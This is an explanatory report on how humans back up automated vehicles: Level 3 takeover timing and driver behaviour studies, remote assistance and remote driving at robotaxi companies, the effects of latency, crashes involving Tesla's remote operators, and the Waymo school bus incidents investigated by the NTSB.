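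The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. In the meantime, the automated driving system must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop at once.

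At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers 278 metres in those 10 seconds. It then needs further distance to stop, equal to the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The regulation's target is braking no harder than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
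| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At a steady 100 km/h, that is at least 374 metres before the event. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, by which point the event may be much closer. If a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about five seconds, so the ADS has to brake by itself.

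### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the largest summary of the experiments, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown.

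Zhang and colleagues then looked at studies that had changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer* |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer* |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
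| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s shorter* |
| A request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 s shorter* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The first row reflects what drivers choose to do rather than what they can do. When they have more time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, as a designer would want. This may also be why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests. A short takeover time is therefore a poor design target. Zhang and colleagues recommend using longer-range sensors to give drivers more time, and banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

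The effect of traffic on takeover time is uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. Traffic gives drivers more to check but also makes the situation feel more urgent, so the result may depend on how each experiment balanced the two.

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In most of the studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. The averages also left out participants who never responded. A private driver might go for weeks without a request and be much less ready for one than a volunteer who knows something is about to happen.

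Drivers who are slow to take over matter more than average ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. In a hypothetical example, takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, about 0.3% of drivers take longer than 10 seconds. If the mean rises to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 3, about 6% do. The mean rises by two thirds, but the share of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds rises more than 20-fold. Very slow responses may be more common in practice than in this example, because some drivers fall asleep.

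### A week of Level 3 driving

Most experiments last about an hour, which is too short to show what habits people form. Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019), in *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, had 49 experienced drivers make the same half-hour commute in a Nottingham simulator on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway. The drivers had been told that they might have to resume driving with appropriate notice, and they brought whatever they liked to pass the time.

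*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, reports that drivers trusted the car almost immediately. Their average trust rating was 5.4 out of 7 on the first day and generally rose during the week. More than 80% of drivers used a phone, others read or worked on laptops, and a few slept. Drivers spent about 70% of the automated stretch looking at phones, laptops or reading material on Monday and over 80% on Friday.

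On four of the days, the car told drivers to prepare 60 seconds before handing over and to resume control 10 seconds before. A later paper from the same group summarises the result as drivers responding more slowly on each visit. The detailed measurements, which compare Monday with Friday, are more mixed:

| After the 60-second warning | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first look at the road | 7 s | 4 s |
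| Average time between first and second looks | 4 s | 7 s |
| Average time to put both hands on the wheel | 16 s | 20 s |
| Drivers who carried on with their activity or were packing it away | 14 | 17 |
| Drivers looking at the road when they got control | 22 | 39 |
| Drivers visibly startled by the handover | 26 | 6 |

By Friday, drivers glanced up sooner and then went back to what they were doing, apparently because they had learned how much time they had. This is reasonable when the warning always lasts a minute, but it would be dangerous if they came to expect a minute even when the warning was shorter. They may also have learned where on the route the handover came, which would not help them in an emergency.

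Their driving was poor at first but improved over the week. On Monday, the average driver drifted more than two metres from the lane centre within three seconds and was still out of lane after ten. By Thursday and Friday, the average driver stayed in lane. Unfamiliarity with the simulator's steering may have caused part of Monday's drift, and Burnett and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real roads.

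On Thursday the simulated car ran into thick fog and sounded an urgent alarm, giving drivers only 10 seconds' notice to take over. They then kept their lane better than on any other day, probably because the alarm made them concentrate. Their trust was as high as ever the next day, so one emergency was evidently not enough to make them more cautious.

The researchers also tested two displays. In the fog, drivers who could see the state of the car's sensors throughout the trip had looked at the road and had a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner. The second display told drivers to check for hazards before taking control, and about 36% of them checked both side mirrors. Among drivers told only to take control, about 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. Several drivers did not check their mirrors despite the prompt, and the extra checks did not make driving steadier immediately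 afterwards.

Training may help too. In a second Nottingham study, described by the University of Nottingham (2020), drivers learned a checklist called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"). They behaved in a more measured way than a group given different training, and better understood what the car could and couldn't do.

### What a passenger changes

The Nottingham group next added a front-seat passenger. In *Two For The Road*, Large, Harvey and colleagues studied 17 pairs of friends, partners or co-workers on three simulated motorway trips. This time, on ordinary trips, the driver had to decide when to take over to leave at the right junction.

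Five of the 17 drivers missed their exit on the first trip. Two asked for control too late and three never asked, some of them because they were absorbed in a game with their passenger. One pair were playing chess on their phones. The car issued no takeover request, and these drivers had completely lost track of the journey.

Other passengers helped by reading road signs, discussing when to take over and telling drivers not to fall asleep. The pairs often just faced forwards and talked, commenting on the traffic. The study had no group of drivers travelling alone, so it cannot show whether passengers do more good than harm. The people in each pair also knew each other. A bus driver carrying 40 strangers would get less help with the route and probably more interruptions.

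### Professional drivers

There is much less evidence on professional drivers. In a simulation of truck platooning, in which trucks followed one another automatically, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request. Driving experience would not shorten that movement much, but a fixed screen or a ban on holding devices would.

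The MultiCAV bus drivers in Oxfordshire were never allowed to look away, so they provide no evidence of how well bus drivers take over after doing so. A bus company has some advantages over a carmaker, since it can choose its drivers, forbid phones and rehearse takeovers on the actual route. The one-second gain from a single previous takeover suggests that rehearsal is worthwhile. But a poor takeover is more dangerous on a bus, because hard braking or a swerve that would only alarm people in a car can throw standing passengers to the floor.

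### Loss of manual skill

Drivers can be clumsy after a takeover even though they still know how to drive. Burnett and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell and colleagues (2016), who changed a car's steering ratio between laps of a circuit. Drivers turned the wheel too much or too little even when they knew about the change, and had to relearn the feel of the steering by driving. Something similar may happen after automated driving, when speed and road conditions have changed since the driver last steered. In the Nottingham study, 57% of drivers looked down to find the pedals on the first day, and 44% still did so on the fifth.

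The researchers compared drivers' control after the takeover with their manual driving earlier in the same trip. After the takeover, their position in the lane varied by about 13 centimetres more, and their speed by 1.9 mph more. But they were now driving in fog, which makes any driver less steady, so automation alone can't explain the difference.

None of this measures what happens after months or years of letting a car drive. Airline pilots provide better evidence on that. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Haslbeck and Hoermann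 (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reported less reassuring results on handling. When 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, recent practice affected their precision.

As with pilots, drivers' skills probably fade without practice, and their judgement may fade before their handling does. But the size of the effect in pilots can't be applied to drivers, because pilots have regular simulator checks, a colleague beside them and, at cruising height, often minutes to sort out a problem. Pilots are also supposed to follow the flight while the autopilot is on, whereas a Level 3 driver is allowed to ignore the road. A company that expects staff to drive only occasionally should therefore schedule manual driving for them that includes decisions in traffic as well as steering and braking.

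### Can someone who looks away be a backup?

Critics of Level 3 argue that a person who is free to look away cannot be a dependable backup. In the foreword to Burnett and colleagues' report, Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, says drivers will need time to put away papers or laptops, and in the worst case to wake up. He doubts that advising them to stay alert will be enough. The Nottingham results support this view. Drivers stopped watching the road almost at once, and an emergency did not reduce their trust. After taking over, they drove unsteadily for up to 10 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than half a kilometre during a 10-second warning and 10 seconds of unsteady driving.

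Defenders can reply that Regulation 157 doesn't rely on the driver alone, because the car stops if the driver is asleep. The drivers who took 16 to 20 seconds to grasp the wheel knew they had a minute, so their times don't prove that 10 seconds is too short. Zhang and colleagues don't think their own data can establish a safe figure, but they cite earlier reviewers who considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds about right.

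Warning the driver and stopping the car if they don't respond works well for planned handovers. A car that knows its motorway stretch ends in two kilometres can warn the driver a minute ahead. For sudden problems, this works only if the automated driving system (ADS) can keep driving safely for another 10 seconds and then find somewhere safe to stop, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. If the ADS can do all this reliably, it hardly needs the driver as a backup, and the driver's main use is to keep the trip going.

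The automatic stop also protects only against a driver who does nothing. It helps less when a driver wakes suddenly and jerks the wheel, because drivers can override the system at any time. Burnett and colleagues suggest that a car might test the driver's control and attention before handing over fully, and Russell and colleagues favour a period of shared control. Either approach would address this weakness better than a louder alarm.

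Regulators are still working out the driver's role. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, responded that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that the role of a "fallback user" must be clear (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

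Few Level 3 cars have reached the market. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it launched in January 2026, reportedly because demand was weak and the system was expensive. BMW reportedly planned to drop its system from the revised 7 Series. Private buyers in Europe and the United States therefore probably have few or no new Level 3 cars to choose from in late 2026. China approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, in December 2025, but initially only for fleet companies on specified roads.

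## Answering a vehicle's request for help from a distance

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to receive a takeover request, so when its automated driving system (ADS) cannot resolve an exception, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent has not been following the trip and sees the scene only on a screen. Unlike a Level 3 driver, who must be ready to take over the driving, the agent normally only has to answer the question while the ADS keeps the vehicle safe.

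### From question to logged answer

*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) gives the example of a construction zone where cones narrow two lanes to one. Some cones are out of line or have fallen over, so it is unclear which lane the workers meant to close. The sensors may detect every cone, but the software has low confidence in any one interpretation of the layout. The vehicle slows down, moves to the side of the lane if it can, and sends a request for help along with its sensor data.

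A vehicle that asks for help must stay safe whether or not anyone replies. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that a driverless truck whose request went unanswered would still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

At Waymo, software passes each request to an available agent who holds the right certification. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live feeds from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. A van that stopped ten seconds ago looks the same in a live picture as one that has been parked all morning, so rewinding helps the agent decide whether the van is worth waiting behind.

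In Miller's example, the agent replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The ADS compares this with its own sensor data. If the left lane looks clear, the vehicle proceeds. If something is in the way, the ADS can reject the guidance, send another question or stay where it is. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the exchange takes seconds on average. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet.

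Some requests for help cannot be resolved remotely. In those cases, Motional, which runs its remote assistance from Las Vegas, leaves the car in a minimal risk condition and may send field staff.

All of these companies log what their agents do. May Mobility writes every agent's proposal to the vehicle's log and records agents' screens throughout their shifts. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool. After a bad manoeuvre, investigators need to know what the agent saw and answered, and what the ADS did with the answer. Without knowing what the agent saw, they can't tell whether the agent was careless or had a poor picture. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to agents, so the screen recording may be the only evidence of what the agent was looking at.

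### Kinds of answer and how they go wrong

Agents' answers range from a single fact to a complete route:

| Answer | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or a fact | Confirming which lane a row of cones closes | The agent misreads the picture, and the ADS bases its plan on a false fact |
| Lane choice | Telling the car to use the left lane | The lane closes again further on, where the cameras cannot see |
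| Drawn path | Suggesting a way round a truck in a narrow street | The agent misjudges a gap or overlooks a kerb, or somebody walks into the path |
| Permission to proceed | Approving the car's own plan for passing a blocked pick-up area | The agent approves too readily, or the traffic changes after the approval |

Some answers also lift a restriction that normally applies. Waymo's cars do not usually cross private driveways, but the company shows an agent guiding a car across one to make more room for a truck on a blocked street. May Mobility's agents can approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. Mistakes here could be more serious, because the restriction exists for a reason and the agent has only a few seconds to decide whether to lift it.

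The companies rely mainly on the ADS to protect against bad advice by checking it. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous guidance. This claim is believable for physical conflicts, such as when Waymo's car held back from a suggested path because of a cyclist.

The check is much weaker when the danger depends on what a scene means, and the ADS is least able to catch a wrong answer about whatever prompted its request. The car in the construction zone asked whether the left lane was open because it could not tell. It can confirm only that the lane is empty, and an empty lane may lead to wet concrete or to workers around a bend. In the Austin school bus error, a Waymo car acted on an agent's incorrect information, and there was presumably no obstacle in its path for the sensors to detect.

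Advice can also become outdated before the car acts on it. May Mobility's software blocks expired commands, and several companies say their vehicles recheck conditions at the moment of the manoeuvre. Both measures help with outdated advice, but neither corrects advice that was wrong from the start.

### How quickly agents understand a scene

An agent who opens a request has to work out where the vehicle is, what is moving around it and why it stopped. Psychologists call this understanding "situation awareness". Mutzenich (2022), a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to build situation awareness, starts from the premise that they will inevitably have less of it than someone in the vehicle.

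IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* describes a simulator study in which people in a mock control room watched between three and nine self-driving cars and decided whether a standby driver should step in. They took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 mph covers about 174 metres in that time, so a person in a control room cannot prevent an imminent collision. An agent with a single question to answer may well be faster than someone scanning several screens for trouble, though the people in the study had the advantage of already watching the cars when something went wrong.

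*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Its 37 participants acted as remote assistants for a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at a failed traffic signal before a left turn across two lanes of oncoming traffic. They watched the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to authorise the turn. Each participant did this 24 times, half of them in fog that cut visibility to 25 metres. In half the trials, the display used simulated sensor data to draw boxes around relevant road users.

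Fog caused more collisions, and people rated themselves less aware of the scene. The boxes reduced collisions and raised awareness, and with them people performed about as well in fog as in clear weather. The same group had found this benefit in an earlier experiment in 2025. The boxes also made people slower to decide. Schrank and colleagues had counted slowness as poor performance, but someone who can see more cyclists has more reasons to wait, and a bus already stopped at a junction can usually stay there a few seconds longer.

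The team also compared three camera positions. People decided faster with an overhead view than with one from above and behind the bus. Camera position did not significantly affect collisions, and its effect on other measures depended on the fog and the boxes. An operator would probably do better to let agents switch views than to look for a single best one.

These collisions do not predict how often a real vehicle would crash, because the participants were ordinary drivers with a few minutes' practice and the simulated bus evidently did not brake when someone cleared the turn at a bad moment. The experiment therefore measured human judgement without the ADS's check. The boxes can also only mark road users that the sensors have detected. If fog hides a cyclist from the sensors, the box disappears and the ADS cannot reject the agent's mistake.

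The method agents use to answer a request also matters. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated vehicles past motorway roadworks using three methods called path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance. Up to four vehicles sent requests at once. People clearly preferred path planning and found it the most usable, although it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. The vehicles began at about 120 km/h and the display showed 200 metres ahead, or six seconds of travel at that speed. With so little time, an awkward tool could easily leave requests unanswered. The sample was small, but a company could cheaply repeat the comparison with its own agents before choosing a design.

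### How often agents step in

In a letter of 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked each of seven companies how many assistance sessions it had per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of them would say, his office reported on 31 March.

Waymo declined to disclose how often its vehicles request help, calling the figures trade secrets. It said the raw number of requests was not material because the automated driving system resolves most of them before an agent replies, and that requests per mile had fallen as the software improved. May Mobility also withheld its figures, arguing that companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead. Motional gave no frequency either, but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

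The companies' objection to raw request counts is reasonable. If one fleet sends 100 requests in 1,000 miles and resolves 95 of them before anyone answers, while another sends 20 over the same distance and needs an answer to every one, the first makes five times as many requests but depends on people a quarter as often. Publishing only the number of requests would make the first fleet look worse and might encourage engineers to make vehicles send fewer requests when they should send more.

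But this argument does not cover the second half of the senator's question. The share of sessions in which a person changed the plan would show directly how much the service depends on people. It would be even better to have separate counts of requests, answers, answers that the ADS rejected and answers that later proved wrong. A company could publish all of these figures without revealing how its software works, though a competitor could learn something about its progress from them.

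The only figure in circulation for how often automated vehicles need human help is old. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* cites Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, as confirming that its cars needed help about every four to five miles. Cruise has since closed, and no evidence shows that its figure applies to the fleets now on the road.

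### Which companies let staff drive remotely

Six of the seven companies told the senator that their agents do not drive. Zoox's tacticians have a tool that shows what the ADS detects and its next planned action, and they can assess the scene or suggest a path. Showing the planned action is sensible because an agent can see when a car is about to do the right thing and leave it alone. Zoox also monitors how busy its tacticians are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do. Nuro, a Californian company that develops driving software, describes its agents' input as limited and structured, and says that the ADS can override it. Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane is the closest of these designs to remote driving, but as of February it had not been used on the road.

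Tesla is the exception because its agents can drive the car remotely if other measures fail. They can first nudge the car slightly forward or backward, change a waypoint, unlock the doors or reboot the system. Tesla says that direct control must begin from a standstill, and that the software first checks the connection and the vehicle's health, then limits speed and acceleration. The safeguards it lists do not include automatic braking for obstacles during remote driving.

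Remote driving can clear a blocked junction sooner than a field crew could. However, the company loses the check that the ADS makes on an agent's advice, so a mistake by an agent who is steering directly affects the vehicle's motion.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), a proposed framework for these terms, classifies a system by how the person and vehicle interact. Companies sometimes point to their equipment when arguing about what to call a system, but under this framework a control room with a steering wheel is not necessarily a remote driving centre. In a harder case, the vehicle draws a suggested path on the camera picture and a person follows it by hand. The framework still classifies this as remote driving, although the software has done part of the planning.

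There is less evidence on Chinese companies. Miller says that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide have remote operators who can drive their vehicles. Waymo also told the senator that some US and Chinese companies use remote driving. Miller is an outside commentator and Waymo is a competitor, so their statements are reasonable evidence that the capability exists but give little detail on how often staff use it, at what speeds or under which safeguards. Practice also varies within China. The Pony.ai employee in Beijing who checked on cars during the hailstorm was doing remote assistance, and the cars had pulled over by themselves.

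### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the control centre. A remote driver suffers from it twice. The picture arrives late, and then the command arrives late at the car, which needs still more time to turn its wheels or apply its brakes. The car keeps moving throughout:

| Delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 40 mph |
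|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 300 ms | 1.3 m | 5.4 m |
| 750 ms | 3.4 m | 13.4 m |

Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a remotely driven car. The camera image takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver, who needs one second to react, and the brake command takes another 80 milliseconds to reach the car. At 40 mph, the car travels almost 25 metres before it starts to brake. If the driver were on board and reacted just as fast, it would travel 18 metres. The extra seven metres could decide whether the car hits the child. At 10 mph the extra distance is 1.7 metres, which is a good argument for a low speed limit on remote driving.

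Experiments broadly agree that remote control suffers once delay reaches about 300 milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a small mobile robot under six levels of delay, and their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Judging by its statistics, the study had only ten participants, and a small robot is not a car, but the senator's office cites earlier driving research that also treats 300 milliseconds as dangerous. *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights* gives a stricter limit of 170 milliseconds for the whole loop, including the remote driver's response. That is hard to take literally, because people need about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

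The vehicle itself can cause more of the delay than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test over a mobile network in which the car took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, largely because of its own control system and steering mechanism. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). A company that reports only its network delay may therefore be leaving out the longest part of the total delay.

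A changing delay is worse for remote drivers than a steady one, because they can learn to turn the wheel slightly early only if the delay stays the same. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that support this. In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment, people still drove well enough when the delay changed, but those who noticed an unannounced change seemed more frustrated. A simple remedy is to show remote drivers the current delay and to stop the car if the delay rises or varies too much.

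Remote drivers also have to judge by eye what a driver in the seat would feel through the wheel and the body. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed data from remote driving on the streets of Las Vegas, with a safety driver in each car, and identified both this lack of physical feedback and latency as problems. Drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. Practice therefore helps, but drivers get little of it at a company that uses remote driving only as a rare last resort.

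A delay of a few hundred milliseconds hardly matters when a remote agent is only giving advice. A pedestrian can walk 14 metres while the agent spends ten seconds studying a scene, and a 300-millisecond delay adds about 40 centimetres. Because the scene can change while the agent studies it, the ADS has to check it again before moving, whatever the delay.

This weakens one of the criticisms from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which compared delays across the industry and warned that every millisecond counts. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Its figures are still useful, particularly for what is missing:

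| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

*A dash means that the office's report gives no figure.*

The office objects to Waymo's Philippine centres because their delay is 100 milliseconds longer than that of Waymo's US centres. This is a minor difference for a car that is waiting for advice. It is more worrying that Tesla gave neither a typical nor a worst-case figure for its delay. Delay matters most at Tesla because it is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely.

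A complete loss of connection is a more serious problem for remote assistance than a slow link. Several companies say that their vehicles will then find a safe place to stop. The senator's office takes this as a sign that the vehicles rely on their agents, which is fair for finishing the trip but doesn't show that they need an agent to avoid a crash. Stopping can also cause trouble if the vehicle was already stuck in a bad place and the agent was trying to get it out.

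### Collisions under Tesla's remote control

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the four in Austin and Dallas, and *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) describes the one in Houston.

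| Date and place | What the car did under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Drove from a dead-end street onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Touched a parked SUV while squeezing between it and a concrete mixer truck | 0.4 mph |
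| August 2026, Austin | Hit a dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

All five cars hit stationary objects, which suggests that the operators had trouble judging the space around the car rather than reacting to traffic. Delay could have contributed to the two faster collisions, since a car at 9 mph travels 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds. It is unlikely to explain the Dallas collision, where the car would have moved about five centimetres in that time, unless the car was already almost touching the object. Better views of the car's corners, or automatic braking near obstacles, might have prevented that collision more reliably than a faster network.

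The speeds were all within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which probably kept the damage small but did not stop cars from leaving the road. The first two collisions happened despite the presence of a safety monitor on board, with no passengers in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Lambert notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. The reports would show this however rarely takeovers fail, because when an operator frees a car without hitting anything, there is no crash to report. Five collisions in 50 takeovers would be an alarming failure rate of 10%, while five in 5,000 would be 0.1%. Tesla refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often its operators step in, so nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

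The count of five may not be complete either. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that two of the five reports did not mark a remote operator in the field for one. The operator was mentioned only in the written descriptions, which Tesla had kept confidential until May 2026. Tesla also recorded its ADS as engaged in all five crashes, although a person was driving, so anyone who searches the database by its coded fields alone will miscount.

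Motorhead also found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, which fits the companies' statements that their staff do not drive. But an agent's bad advice can contribute to a crash without anyone describing the agent as a driver, so this finding doesn't show that advice is safer than remote driving.

Calculating a useful failure rate would require the number of takeovers, the distance driven and the number of collisions, including those too minor to report. Even then, an ordinary driver's crash rate per mile would be a poor comparison. In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so the operators started in places where driving was difficult. Field crews who drive stuck cars out of similar places would be a fairer comparison.

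## Checking the machine's judgement and giving it correct answers

An agent who cannot steer a robotaxi can still send it past a stopped school bus by answering one question wrongly. The agent can also approve a wrong proposal from the ADS. A safe service has to guard against both mistakes. The best-documented failure so far happened in Austin, Texas, where an agent gave a wrong answer.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

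NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of an incident on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, an empty Waymo was travelling east on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. A westbound school bus had stopped in its right-hand lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (folding stop signs on the side of the bus) out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

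The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. While the Waymo stood still, its ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

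The agent was in the United States, so the case is not evidence about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was asked what the bus's lights were doing, and answering that doesn't require knowledge of Texas law. The bus was still showing its signals when the Waymo drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

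The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the passing to human error, but the investigators left the probable cause open. The layout of the road suggests some possible reasons for the answer. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo and the bus and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights can look dark in individual video frames. The agent may also have seen traffic flowing past the bus and assumed that its signals were off.

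Other drivers may have influenced the ADS too. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the ADS's query, but the NTSB describes the two events without saying that one caused the other.

According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026), the NTSB has since expanded its investigation to include a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can then make recommendations, but it cannot enforce them.

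### What the ADS can reject

The senator's office contrasts the Austin case with the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is easier to believe about an obstacle in the road than about the meaning of a signal. Zoox makes the broadest promise in its reply, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The office attributes the assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla does not say in its published letter that its car will reject a wrong answer. The letter describes only limits on when and how fast staff can move the car, and checks on the connection and the vehicle's health.

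In its paperwork for an earlier recall, Waymo says its sensors could still detect people while a car drove past a stopped bus. That reduces the danger, but the car still has to stop, because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see the child until very late.

A better check would compare the agent's answer with how sure the ADS already was. Suppose agents answer correctly 98% of the time, and the ADS gives each of 1,000 buses a 90% chance of having active signals. If that estimate is accurate, 900 of the buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong, and the car should not move based on a single "No".

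If the ADS puts the chance at 10%, the same agents give 2 wrong "No" answers and 882 correct ones, so 0.2% of their "No" answers are wrong. A "No" from an equally careful agent can therefore justify moving in one case but not in another. The NTSB has not published how confident the ADS was in Austin. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could proceed confidently, so the request alone does not show how uncertain the ADS was.

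### The recall fixed a different fault

Waymo had recalled its software a month before the Austin incident because of a mistake the ADS made by itself. Its cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Together, these could lead a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

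NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations linked to this fault between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after a news report from Atlanta. A Waymo there had stopped at a side street, then steered around the front of a bus and down its left side, close to children getting off.

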